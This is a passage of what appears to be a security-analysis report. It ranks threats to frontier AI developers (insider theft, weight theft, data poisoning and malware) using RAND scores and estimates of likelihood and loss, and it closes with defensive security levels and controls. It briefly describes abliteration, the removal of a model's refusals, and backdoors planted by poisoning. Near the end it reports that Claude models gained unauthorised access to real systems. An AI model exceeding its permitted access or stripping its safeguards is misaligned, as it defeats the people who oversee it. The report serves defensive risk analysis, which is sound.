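| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using credentials that someone left exposed | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting in through a vendor that holds the company's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
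| Extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Parameter extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An amateur with a few days has about a 50% chance of tricking someone at an ordinary company. Bribery is beyond a lone hacker but well within reach of a criminal syndicate. Getting an agent hired takes years of preparation, so only states score above 1 for it. Across all 38 attack vectors, amateurs have no scores of 4 or 5, OC3 attackers have 13, and the most capable states have 29.

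The table can't be used to rank the four threats against one another. Nevo and colleagues treat an insider as a class of attacker, so the table has no row for an engineer who copies files on his own initiative, as Linwei Ding did at Google. The rows on bribery and extortion only cover how easily an outsider could get an insider's help. Malware is spread over several rows, and weight theft is the goal of every attack in the table. Data poisoning is missing because RAND considered it less likely to be part of a plan to steal weights.

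### Where the scores come from

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six came from government national security, six from the information security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers first asked the experts for estimates, then showed them draft scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore rounded judgements, not averages of 32 answers. People's estimates also tend to move towards a number they have already seen. A draft score may have gone unchallenged because it was right or because few experts looked at it closely.

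The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, including social engineering and exposed credentials. Their answers varied widely on supply-chain attacks and human intelligence, so the score of 5 for tricking staff is more reliable than the 4 for bribery. They also agreed more about criminals and amateurs than about states. They increasingly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but RAND did not score this.

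The experts agreed mainly that nobody could be sure about attacks specific to AI. RAND marked all five of these vectors as likely to change quickly. One of them, distillation, scored only 2 for OC4 attackers in 2024, but by 2026 Anthropic and three US agencies were describing Chinese companies doing it on a large scale. The score may have been too low, or the experts may have had in mind a closer copy than those companies have obtained. It's hard to tell which, because nobody has measured how much of the original models the copies reproduce.

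### What a score measures

Each score is for one operation by one attacker against an average technology company. The company is assumed to have only the basic security available everywhere, equivalent to the first of RAND's five security levels. For attacks on a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed that the company also had that defence. A frontier AI developer probably has better defences, which would lower many of the scores.

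The scores also describe the most capable attacker in each class. This matters most for OC3, which includes both criminal syndicates and employees with a grudge. Its score of 4 for bribery applies to a well-funded syndicate rather than a disgruntled researcher.

An attack counts as successful if it completes a useful step towards the weights, even if several more attacks have to follow. Running a program on a random laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count.

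It is tempting to multiply the scores to get the chance of a complete theft. Suppose a syndicate has to trick an employee, expand the access this gives it, and find a poorly protected copy of the weights. For OC3 attackers, those vectors score 5, 5 and 3. Taking the middle of each band gives:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 41%

The 41% estimate isn't sound. RAND's definition of a score already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out any other attacks that must come first, so multiplying the scores counts the early obstacles twice, which lowers the estimate. Two other problems raise it: none of the three vectors covers moving several terabytes out of the company unnoticed, and all three scores assume a company with only basic security. There is no good way to tell how far these errors cancel out.

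The scores account for an attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the risk, but not for the number of attackers or how often they try. If thousands of people try an attack with a 2% chance of success, it will cause more trouble than an attack that has a 60% chance but is never tried.

### The effect of repetition

If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is:

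P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 20% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Repeated attempts can therefore make an attack in RAND's lowest band likely to succeed. But the band is wide, and the result depends heavily on where in it the attack falls.

| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
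|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the total chance of success, but it still treats a vector as feasible for a class of attacker only if the score is above 1. It uses this rule to help decide at which security level a company should introduce each defence. The rule makes sense for a military takeover of a data centre, which nobody will try many times, but it is less suitable for attacks that software can repeat with little effort. An attack that works 5% of the time would count as infeasible for amateurs, even though at least one would almost certainly succeed if a hundred tried it.

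Repetition also helps explain why vendor break-ins are common even though a single attempt often fails. Suppose a company shares information with 50 vendors, and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. These numbers are invented, but a large AI developer could easily have 50 vendors.

The formula works only if the attempts are independent, and attempts against the same company rarely are. If 20% of companies have a software flaw that always lets an attacker in, one attempt to exploit it at a randomly chosen company has a 20% chance of success. Ten attempts at that company still have only a 20% chance of at least one success, because the company either has the flaw or it doesn't.

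Most cases fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose half of all companies are well defended, so that each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the other half are poorly defended, with a 38% chance. The average for a single attempt is still 20%. After ten attempts, an attacker has an 18% chance of getting into a well-defended company and a 99% chance of getting into a poorly defended one. The average is then 59%, compared with 89% if every company had a 20% chance per attempt. A company's own defenses are a better guide to its risk than the average.

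An attempt can also affect whether later ones succeed. If the third person to receive a phishing message reports it, the security team can block it for everyone else. An attacker can also learn from a failed login, for example by finding out which second login step the company uses.

A single compromise can also let attackers into many companies. The first LiteLLM attack had many corporate victims, but the attackers had to compromise LiteLLM only once. Counting each victim as a separate success would greatly overstate how often such attacks work. Across the industry, supply-chain attacks are likely to bring long quiet periods and then many victims at once.

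There is little public information about how many attempts states make. Nevo and colleagues cite a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a 2023 statement in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Most of those hackers presumably don't work on AI companies, but a government with even a small share of that workforce can keep trying attacks that take little effort, such as phishing, even if many fail. In contrast, even the most advanced states run few OC5 operations, and they tailor each one to its target.

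### The 2026 ratings for training methods

RAND's second study covered algorithmic insights instead of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published it on 20 July 2026, but its main workshop took place in May 2025, before the year's attacks on LiteLLM and OpenAI. They write that the full scores are in an appendix, but that appendix is about dividing secrets into compartments, and the report contains no table of scores. Readers can therefore compare only the written findings with the 2024 scores.

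The two studies also measured different things. In the 2024 study, a 5 meant that an attack would succeed more than 80% of the time. In the second, the experts gave each attack a yes-or-no rating, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these answers into a five-point scale, so a 5 probably means that almost all the experts considered the attack feasible. An attack with a 10% chance of success could therefore score 1 in the first study and 5 in the second, if all the experts agreed that it was feasible.

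The experts in the second study considered several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering, exposed credentials, badly configured systems and compromised software packages. Amateurs had already scored 3, 3 and 2 for the first three in 2024, but only 1 for tampering with outside code, so the finding on software packages is a much bigger change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute it to the ease of exploiting open-source software, on which most AI development depends. Tampering with hardware remained difficult for the two weakest classes of attacker, because it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

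Some of the difference probably comes from what the attacker wants. Malware on a researcher's laptop can copy a training method directly if the code is there, but for an attacker who wants the weights, the laptop is usually only the first step. The different rating method, or a real increase in attacks on open-source packages between the two studies, may also have contributed. These causes can't be separated without the full scores.

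The ratings for attacks through people also call for caution. The 2024 study gave amateurs a score of 1 for bribery and extortion. The later study rated human intelligence gathering as highly feasible for every class of attacker, probably because it also counted casual conversation.

The second study included data poisoning, but only as a way of making a model leak its developer's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a very sophisticated attack and report no separate score for it. So neither RAND study estimates how likely someone is to succeed with ordinary poisoning, such as planting a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

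### Observed frequencies

A few measured rates support the high scores for simple attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a finding from the 2024 report that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password. At that rate, 55 of every 10,000 changes a company submitted would contain one. A careful company should do better, but an attacker may need only one secret that still works.

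More than 11% of reported data breaches in the United States involved accidental disclosure by the organisation itself, so a count of attacks would miss many leaks. The figure covers all kinds of organisation and can't be used to estimate how often AI companies accidentally disclose data.

In 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half took less than 15 minutes. The companies were not AI laboratories, and the sensitive information could include things of little value to a spy. The result is more worrying for training methods than for model weights, because training methods are sometimes short enough to read off a screen.

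There are too few cases at AI companies to estimate how often each threat occurs, but the number of cases and the quality of the evidence differ a lot between threats. Malicious packages ran on OpenAI's machines in two attacks in the spring of 2026, and Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms with security incidents that autumn. Courts have confirmed a few insider cases, including Ding's theft and the deletion in Beijing. The known leaks of leading models' weights are those of LLaMA and perhaps Mistral's model.

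On poisoning, Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity are "already occurring in the wild", citing Pliny the Liberator's claimed backdoor in DeepSeek R1. They argue that if one person could do this alone, a state or a terrorist group could do far more damage. This would be a good argument if the backdoor were confirmed, but it still has not been.

### Why the known cases mislead

Malware in a public package is unusually easy to discover. Security companies can download the same package as the victims, and they gain publicity by reporting it. Victims may also notice the malware because it crashes machines or runs up enormous bills. Companies often have a legal duty to tell people when thieves take their personal data, which is why Mercor's experts received letters about its breach. They rarely have a similar duty when thieves take only a training method. A breach may therefore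 enter the public record as a loss of names and addresses even if the thieves also took something more valuable.

Prosecutions reveal only some insiders, mainly those who leave records. A company can find file transfers in its logs and give the logs to the FBI, but a researcher who describes a training method over dinner leaves no such record. Companies may also prefer to dismiss an employee quietly. ByteDance dismissed its intern about two months before rumours led it to confirm the case publicly.

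Distillation is visible to the company whose model supplies the answers, but outsiders mostly have to rely on that company's account. AI developers have commercial and political reasons to publicise copying by Chinese rivals, so the reported scale could be too high. It could also be too low, because a rival that buys logs of other people's conversations with the model never appears among the company's customers.

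Poisoning may go unnoticed whether it succeeds or fails. A developer's filters discard failed attempts along with millions of other useless pages, and a working backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger. The easiest poisoners to find are protesters who publish their tools and want AI companies to know about them. Their activity is little guide to how often intelligence services attempt poisoning.

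State espionage is probably the most underreported of these threats. Nevo and colleagues note that most intrusions by the most capable groups go undiscovered for years, and warn that counting detected operations would underestimate such attacks. A 2017 RAND study, cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, found that unknown software flaws were publicly disclosed an average of 6.9 years after an exploit developer discovered them. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans didn't find until 1952.

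The formula for repeated attempts can show how little the absence of known thefts proves. Suppose that each successful theft of weights by a state has a 10% chance of becoming public. If there had been 28 such thefts, the chance that none of them became public would be:

(1 − 0.1)²⁸ ≈ 5%

If each theft had a 10% chance of being discovered, 28 thefts could all go undiscovered, though this would be unlikely. At a 1% chance, the same would be true of almost 300. The 10% is only a guess, and there are too few frontier developers for 300 thefts to be plausible. But the absence of known thefts is compatible with anything from no thefts to a dozen or more.

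Insider espionage, weight theft and poisoning could be more common than they appear, because cases may go undetected. The confirmed malware attacks would still count, so malware's position near the top is fairly secure, but the order below it could change a great deal if more were known.

### A ranking by likelihood

The ranking below compares only how likely each event is to happen at least once in a year to a given leading AI developer, directly or through its suppliers. It draws on RAND's scores and the known cases, and takes into account the biases above. It includes distillation because companies often describe it as theft of the model. One incident can belong in several rows.

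| Place | Event | Reasons | Confidence in the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malware runs on machines at the developer or a supplier, or thieves steal credentials from them | High scores even for criminals, cheap to repeat, and several confirmed cases in 2026 | High |
| 2 | A rival collects the model's answers for distillation | Needs only accounts and money, and several American companies and agencies report it, but most of the evidence comes from the accusers | Moderate to high |
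| 3 | An insider deliberately takes secrets or helps someone else to take them | Both groups of RAND experts were worried about it, and courts have confirmed a few cases | Moderate |
| 4 | Someone steals or leaks the full weights of a leading model | States have strong reasons to try and earlier models have leaked, but a thief has to get past several obstacles | Low |
| 5 | Poisoned data gives an attacker useful control over a released model | Cheap to attempt, but there is no confirmed case and no test at the scale of a frontier model | Very low |

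Small changes in definition would alter some of these rankings. If the third row included careless remarks by staff, it could rank first, since at a company with thousands of employees someone will probably disclose confidential information in a given year. Poisoning would also rank higher if any attempt counted, since some website owners already publish text meant to damage AI models.

The order of the last two threats, weight theft and data poisoning, is close to a guess. Weight theft is fourth because there are at least recorded leaks and a detailed account of how thieves could do it. But one person can try to poison a model from home at almost no cost, and developers have no reliable way to find a hidden trigger. One confirmed backdoor in a widely used model would be enough to reverse the order.

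The ranking also depends on the attacker. Criminals looking for quick money will mostly steal credentials, whereas a state may spend years trying to steal one company's weights. For OC5 attackers, 20 of RAND's 38 vectors score 5, including all five that work through people. If a capable government made one developer's weights a top priority, weight theft would rank much higher for that company.

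## How much damage each threat can do

Malware and stolen credentials are probably the most likely threats, but a company can replace a stolen password the same day, whereas it can't get back a stolen model. The table compares kinds of harm rather than the four threats because malware can either steal or destroy, and an insider could cause any of the harms listed.

| Harm | What the victims lose | Who suffers | Can they undo it? | How long might it go unnoticed? | How fast does its value to the attacker fade? |
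|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Control over who uses the model and for what | The developer, and anyone attacked with the copy | No | Indefinitely, if the thief keeps the copy private | Over months, as better models come out |
| Stolen training methods | Part of the developer's lead | Mainly the developer | No, because a rival can't unlearn them | Indefinitely, especially if someone gave them away in conversation | Over weeks or years, until others find the same method or a better one |
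| A poisoned model | Answers and code they can trust | The developer, its customers and the customers' own users | Partly. The developer can replace the model, but not everything it has written | Until someone finds the trigger | When the developer retires the model, though flawed code may stay in use |
| Stolen credentials and customer data | Privacy and control of accounts | The developer, its customers and its suppliers | Partly. They can cancel keys but not retrieve data | Minutes to months | At once for a cancelled key, slowly for personal data |
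| Deleted files | Work and time | Mainly the developer | Yes, if it has backups | Usually hours | A rival gains only the delay |

### What a thief can do with the weights

A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and close accounts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could not have banned someone running a stolen copy on private machines.

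The stolen model would still refuse some requests, because it was trained to. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people can often easily reverse this training in open models, whose developers publish the weights. The same applies to stolen models. In one technique, called abliteration, someone finds the pattern in the model's internal calculations that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

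A thief can also retrain the model for a purpose its developer forbids, such as writing malware, or use it to train another model on the full token probabilities, which public interfaces mostly hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips, electricity and engineers who can run an unfamiliar design. Twenty-five chips can hold a 2-terabyte model, but they would serve few users, and a company that wanted millions of customers would need a large fleet of servers. The thief also gets no updates. Stolen weights would therefore be more useful to an intelligence service that wants a private tool than to a start-up that wants to compete with the developer.

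### Do open models make the theft pointless?

Stealing a model gives the thief only a few months' advantage if anyone can download an equally good one after that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on average, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many tests. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which favors open models. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the gap between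 open and leading models grew to six months.

The difference in scores suggests a slightly longer gap. Open models were 8 points behind on average, about as far as GPT-5 is behind GPT-5.5. Leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI:

8 ÷ 14 × 12 months ≈ 7 months

How far a model lags behind the frontier varies. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

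These figures may be too low. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some hosting companies may run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and an insider could steal one before its release.

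A few months matter most if the model is good at breaking into computers. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a thief with a six-month lead over open models could automate tasks about 2.4 times as long:

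2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

Newer models then beat the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 out of 10 attempts. On the same network, AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released about two months after Mythos. It did about as well as an older Claude model until step 11, then got no further. The test shows how much a model can improve in a few months, but the network had no active defenders, so it doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

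Most estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability are close to Epoch's estimate of the general gap. AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

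The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Other evidence suggests that a thief would gain less. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report of a WIRED article. A restricted OpenAI model reached about 81% of the goals and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's reached 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to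 $3 with DeepSeek's.

Open models can already do serious damage too, so criminals have little reason to steal a closed model for attacks that an open one can carry out. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and attackers can use that code to work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

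An intelligence service would have more to gain, because some developers give their best hacking models to defenders first, and AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. According to a social media post reproduced by Mediafax, a study found that 13 large American companies with early access to Mythos disclosed about 120% more software flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large companies outside China. A spy with a stolen copy could look for the same flaws and use them before anyone fixed them.

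The open-model argument is therefore strong when applied to a stolen model's commercial value, but weak when applied to the security harm the model can cause. If a company loses its files in March to an attack that used a stolen model, the release of an open model in September doesn't help it. The argument also depends on developers continuing to publish strong models, which they could stop doing at any time.

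### Why training methods may keep their value longer

Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If a model costs C₀ to train today, an equally good one will cost this much after t months, assuming that chip prices stay the same:

C(t) = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/8)

A model that costs $800 million in computing to build today would cost $400 million in eight months and $100 million in two years. Stolen weights therefore lose value even if nobody releases an open model, because rivals can build an equally good model more and more cheaply.

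Better methods lower the cost of training a model, so a thief who steals them gets the savings early. Suppose a developer's secret methods are worth eight months of progress, enough to halve the cost. A thief with $400 million could train a model that would otherwise have cost $800 million, and could use the methods for the next model too.

That example may be an overestimate. The eight-month figure includes methods that researchers published, and outsiders don't know how much of the progress companies have kept secret. Any single method also explains only part of the progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. A method loses its value when someone else discovers it independently or finds a better one.

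The value of a stolen method also depends on how many chips the thief can get. Leading developers have been increasing their training compute about fivefold a year, and better methods have added roughly another threefold. Together that is a 15-fold increase a year, or a doubling about every three months. A stolen method that halves the compute needed is therefore worth about three months of progress to a company that can expand its compute this fast, and about eight months to one that can't get more chips.

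Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to illustrate how good methods can make up for scarce hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite reportedly using about a tenth as much compute. But the well-known cost figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A thief without such resources could still sell a stolen method to someone who has them.

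Open models make stolen weights less valuable but can make stolen methods more valuable. Someone who can't afford to train a large model could download one and improve it with a stolen fine-tuning technique, which takes far less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that such techniques may need particular attention because small teams could use them to strengthen dangerous abilities. They also point out that some methods do good when they spread, such as those that improve medical reasoning, so a theft that harms the developer doesn't always harm everyone else.

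### How harm spreads from a poisoned model

A thief has to use stolen weights to hurt anyone, whereas the developer of a poisoned model unknowingly supplies a harmful product to its customers. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, millions of engineers use a poisoned coding agent that adds subtle security flaws to American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install that software, and the attackers use the flaws to get into financial and military systems.

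In the story, the developer discovers the backdoor after nine months. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so companies and the government have to rewrite much of what the agent wrote. A backdoor this sophisticated is still conjecture, but even a much simpler one would leave customers unsure whether it had affected them.

This uncertainty could cost more than the attack itself. Suppose that 10,000 companies used a poisoned agent, that its trigger appeared at only 20 of them, and that each company had to spend $100,000 on checking its code:

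10,000 × $100,000 = $1 billion

The 20 real victims account for only $2 million of the checking costs. All these figures are invented, but the total depends mainly on how many customers can't rule out an attack. The developer could tell most of those customers that they were safe if it knew the trigger and could search its logs for it.

A programmer can inspect flawed code years later, but it's much harder to find every decision that a slanted briefing influenced. Banerjee and Aarne worry about policymakers who get such briefings, and about intelligence analysts whose AI systems underestimate an enemy. They cite an estimate from the consulting firm Ernst & Young that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

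The cost of repairing a poisoned model depends on when the poison got in. If it got in during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later training. If it got in during pretraining, the developer may be able to restart from a copy saved before training reached the poisoned documents. But developers usually shuffle their data, so the poisoned documents may be scattered through the whole run, leaving no useful clean copy. The developer would then have to start again. For a model like Gemini Ultra, that would take weeks or months and mean repeating training that reportedly cost nearly $200 million.

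Meanwhile, customers would have to use an older model or go without. The developer would also have to check any newer models it had trained on the poisoned model's answers. Draganov and colleagues showed that one model can pass on a preference through answers that never seem to mention it, so deleting the obviously suspicious answers might not be enough.

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from all users at once. If the weights are open, the developer can only publish a warning and a new version, and some users will keep running the old one. However, outside researchers can inspect open weights for backdoors.

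### What malware has cost

Publicly reported losses from malware and stolen credentials are mostly small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Even the bill of nearly $1 million that thieves ran up with stolen AI keys equals only a small part of the cost of a training run. Mercor may have lost more, because Meta paused its work with the company.

These attacks can still be expensive in total because they reach so many companies. If each of the 2,488 corporate domains linked to the first LiteLLM attack belonged to a separate company, and each company spent $20,000 replacing its keys and checking its systems, the total would be about $50 million. The $20,000 is an invented figure, and some of those companies probably lost nothing important, while others may have lost much more.

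Destructive malware can cost a single company hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled computers around the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at $200 million to $300 million. No AI developer has reported anything comparable, but a developer whose training machines stopped working for weeks could face costs on that scale.

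The court in the Beijing deletion case ordered the engineer to pay less than $30,000, which seems low for the loss of several years' training material. Court awards are a poor measure of damage because they depend on what the victim can prove and what the law allows it to recover.

Malware may be only the first step in a theft of model weights. In that case, the cost of replacing passwords is a tiny part of the damage.

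### An expected-loss example

A common way to combine likelihood and damage is to multiply how often an event happens by what it costs each time:

expected loss per year = events per year × loss per event

All the figures in this table are invented. A rate of 0.5 means one event every two years on average, and a rate of 0.02 means one every 50 years.

| Event | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year |
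|---|---|---|---|
| Insider theft of secrets other than weights | 0.5 | $100 million | $50 million |
| Weight theft, higher rate | 0.02 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Weight theft, lower rate | 0.005 | $5 billion | $25 million |

Weight theft is twice as costly as insider theft at the higher rate and half as costly at the lower rate. The two are equally costly at a rate of 0.01 a year, or one weight theft every 100 years. Nobody has measured the real rate, and a company can't tell from the known cases whether its own rate is above or below 0.01.

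More years of experience wouldn't help much in estimating how often model weights are stolen. Suppose ten developers each went ten years without a theft. The chance of this would be about 61% (0.995¹⁰⁰) if each developer's annual probability of theft were 0.005, and about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) if it were 0.02. The clean record would therefore favour the lower rate without ruling out the higher one. Even this assumes that the developers would have noticed every theft.

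The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If stolen weights cost the developer $2 billion instead of $5 billion, the expected loss at the higher rate would fall to $40 million, less than for insider theft. A developer might reasonably estimate $2 billion if it expected open models to catch up within six months, or far more if it expected a foreign government to use the model against its customers.

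An average also doesn't show whether losses come steadily or all at once. A large developer could probably survive losing $100 million every two years, but a single loss of $5 billion could ruin it. The developer might therefore sensibly spend more on preventing weight theft than the expected loss alone would justify.

The example counts only what the developer loses. If a spy used stolen weights to break into a hospital, the hospital would suffer most of the damage, and the customers of a poisoned coding agent would pay to check their own code. A developer that considered only its own expected losses would therefore spend too little on preventing weight theft and data poisoning.

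## Which defences cover which threats, and what companies must do

Developers bear only part of the damage when someone steals or poisons a model, so everyone else depends on developers' promises and legal obligations. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, offer a scale for judging those promises and obligations.

### The five security levels

RAND defines each level by the class of attacker it should stop, and suggests a minimum set of measures for reaching it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

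| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | A second login step, access only to what a job requires, a record of who opened sensitive files | Hardly noticeable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets (OC2) | Weights only on servers, physical security keys for sensitive work, security reviews by outsiders | Staff carry a key, attend regular training and face mock attacks |
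| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Weights usable only through restrictive software, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme | Researchers can't open the weight files and have to wait for approvals |
| SL4 | Most state operations (OC4) | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, no personal devices near the weights, occasional tests of employees' integrity | Computers run only approved programs, and some requests wait for a timed review |
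| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except in production; supervised access for everyone; software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source | Nobody works near the weights alone, and engineers can't plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault |

The first two levels rely mostly on established products and practices, and RAND's experts largely agreed on what they should include. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but SL2 is not designed to stop them, so a company could meet it in full and still have its weights stolen by one disgruntled engineer.

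At SL3, the company has to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. It monitors everything it buys, including air conditioners. It also hires elite outside testers, shows them its designs and code, and has them try what a disloyal employee might do.

SL4 requires a company to give up much more convenience and productivity. It can no longer trust ordinary hardware or software at the most sensitive points, so it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. It also vets its investors and gives the security team enough authority to refuse other managers' requests for exceptions.

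RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers each level is meant to stop. It is more cautious about SL5, the highest level, saying that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

RAND's two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5 could make a large difference. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be:

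SL3: 0.1² = 1%

SL4: 0.1⁴ = 0.01%

SL5: 0.1⁸ = 0.000001%

Real layers are rarely so independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker needs only that administrator's account to get past them all.

RAND does not intend the levels as a pass-or-fail standard. Its experts agreed more about which measures belonged on the lists than about which mattered most, so a company that has adopted nine of ten measures may have left out the most important one. Strength in one area also cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent software does not stop a visitor from walking out with a drive.

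In 2024, Nevo and colleagues named eight urgent measures that frontier companies had not yet fully implemented, and judged most of them feasible within about a year. The measures included keeping model weights on fewer systems, letting fewer people access them, starting insider-threat programmes and hiring outside testers.

### Controls that work against several threats

RAND designed these levels to protect weights, but many of the measures also help against other threats. The table covers five of them.

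| Control | Insiders | Weight theft | Data poisoning | Malware | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | Fewer people can copy or change anything important | Fewer logins lead to the weights | Fewer people can edit datasets and filters | A program on an infected laptop reaches only what its user can | People who need the access can still misuse it |
| Logging | Leaves a record of what each person did | Can reveal large or unusual transfers | Shows which data entered a training run, and when | Shows which machines and logins the attacker used | Stops nothing unless someone acts on the warning |
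| Second-person approval | An insider needs an accomplice | One stolen login is not enough | Can catch late changes to a dataset | Can stop a tampered software release | Fails if the attacker controls both accounts, or the reviewer can't recognise the problem |
| Supplier checks | Cover contractors and vendors' staff | Cover outside hosts that hold copies | Cover bought datasets | Cover packages and build tools | Do nothing about the company's own staff, and may miss a supplier's suppliers |
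| Isolation | Makes it harder to send anything out | Closes network routes to the weights | Has little effect if the company brings in the poisoned data itself | Cuts malware off from whoever controls it | A public product needs a connection |

Poisoning by outsiders is the biggest gap. A company could meet SL4 and still train on web pages that a stranger wrote to plant a backdoor, because its own staff would download the pages and bring them inside its defences. The company would also need to filter its data and test the finished model.

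These controls work better against insiders who tamper with data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing datasets on write-once systems, regularly recalculating checksums, and requiring several people to approve any change. They also suggest planting samples that the filters should reject. If those samples get through, someone may have weakened or replaced the filters. The test cannot reveal poison that the filters were never able to recognise.

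Protecting weights from tampering during training is harder. A finished model has one correct checksum, but training changes the weights constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Keeping a copy after every update would provide a complete history, but it would take an enormous amount of storage. For a 2-terabyte model updated 100,000 times, the copies alone would need:

2 terabytes × 100,000 = 200,000 terabytes

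That is 200 petabytes, not counting other records an investigator would want, such as the data used for each update. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training runs exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of one and compare the results, but they say this needs more research.

Isolation also depends on being set up correctly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents that the company reported in July 2026. The models were supposed to be in tests, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. A spy could use the same kind of mistake to send out stolen weights.

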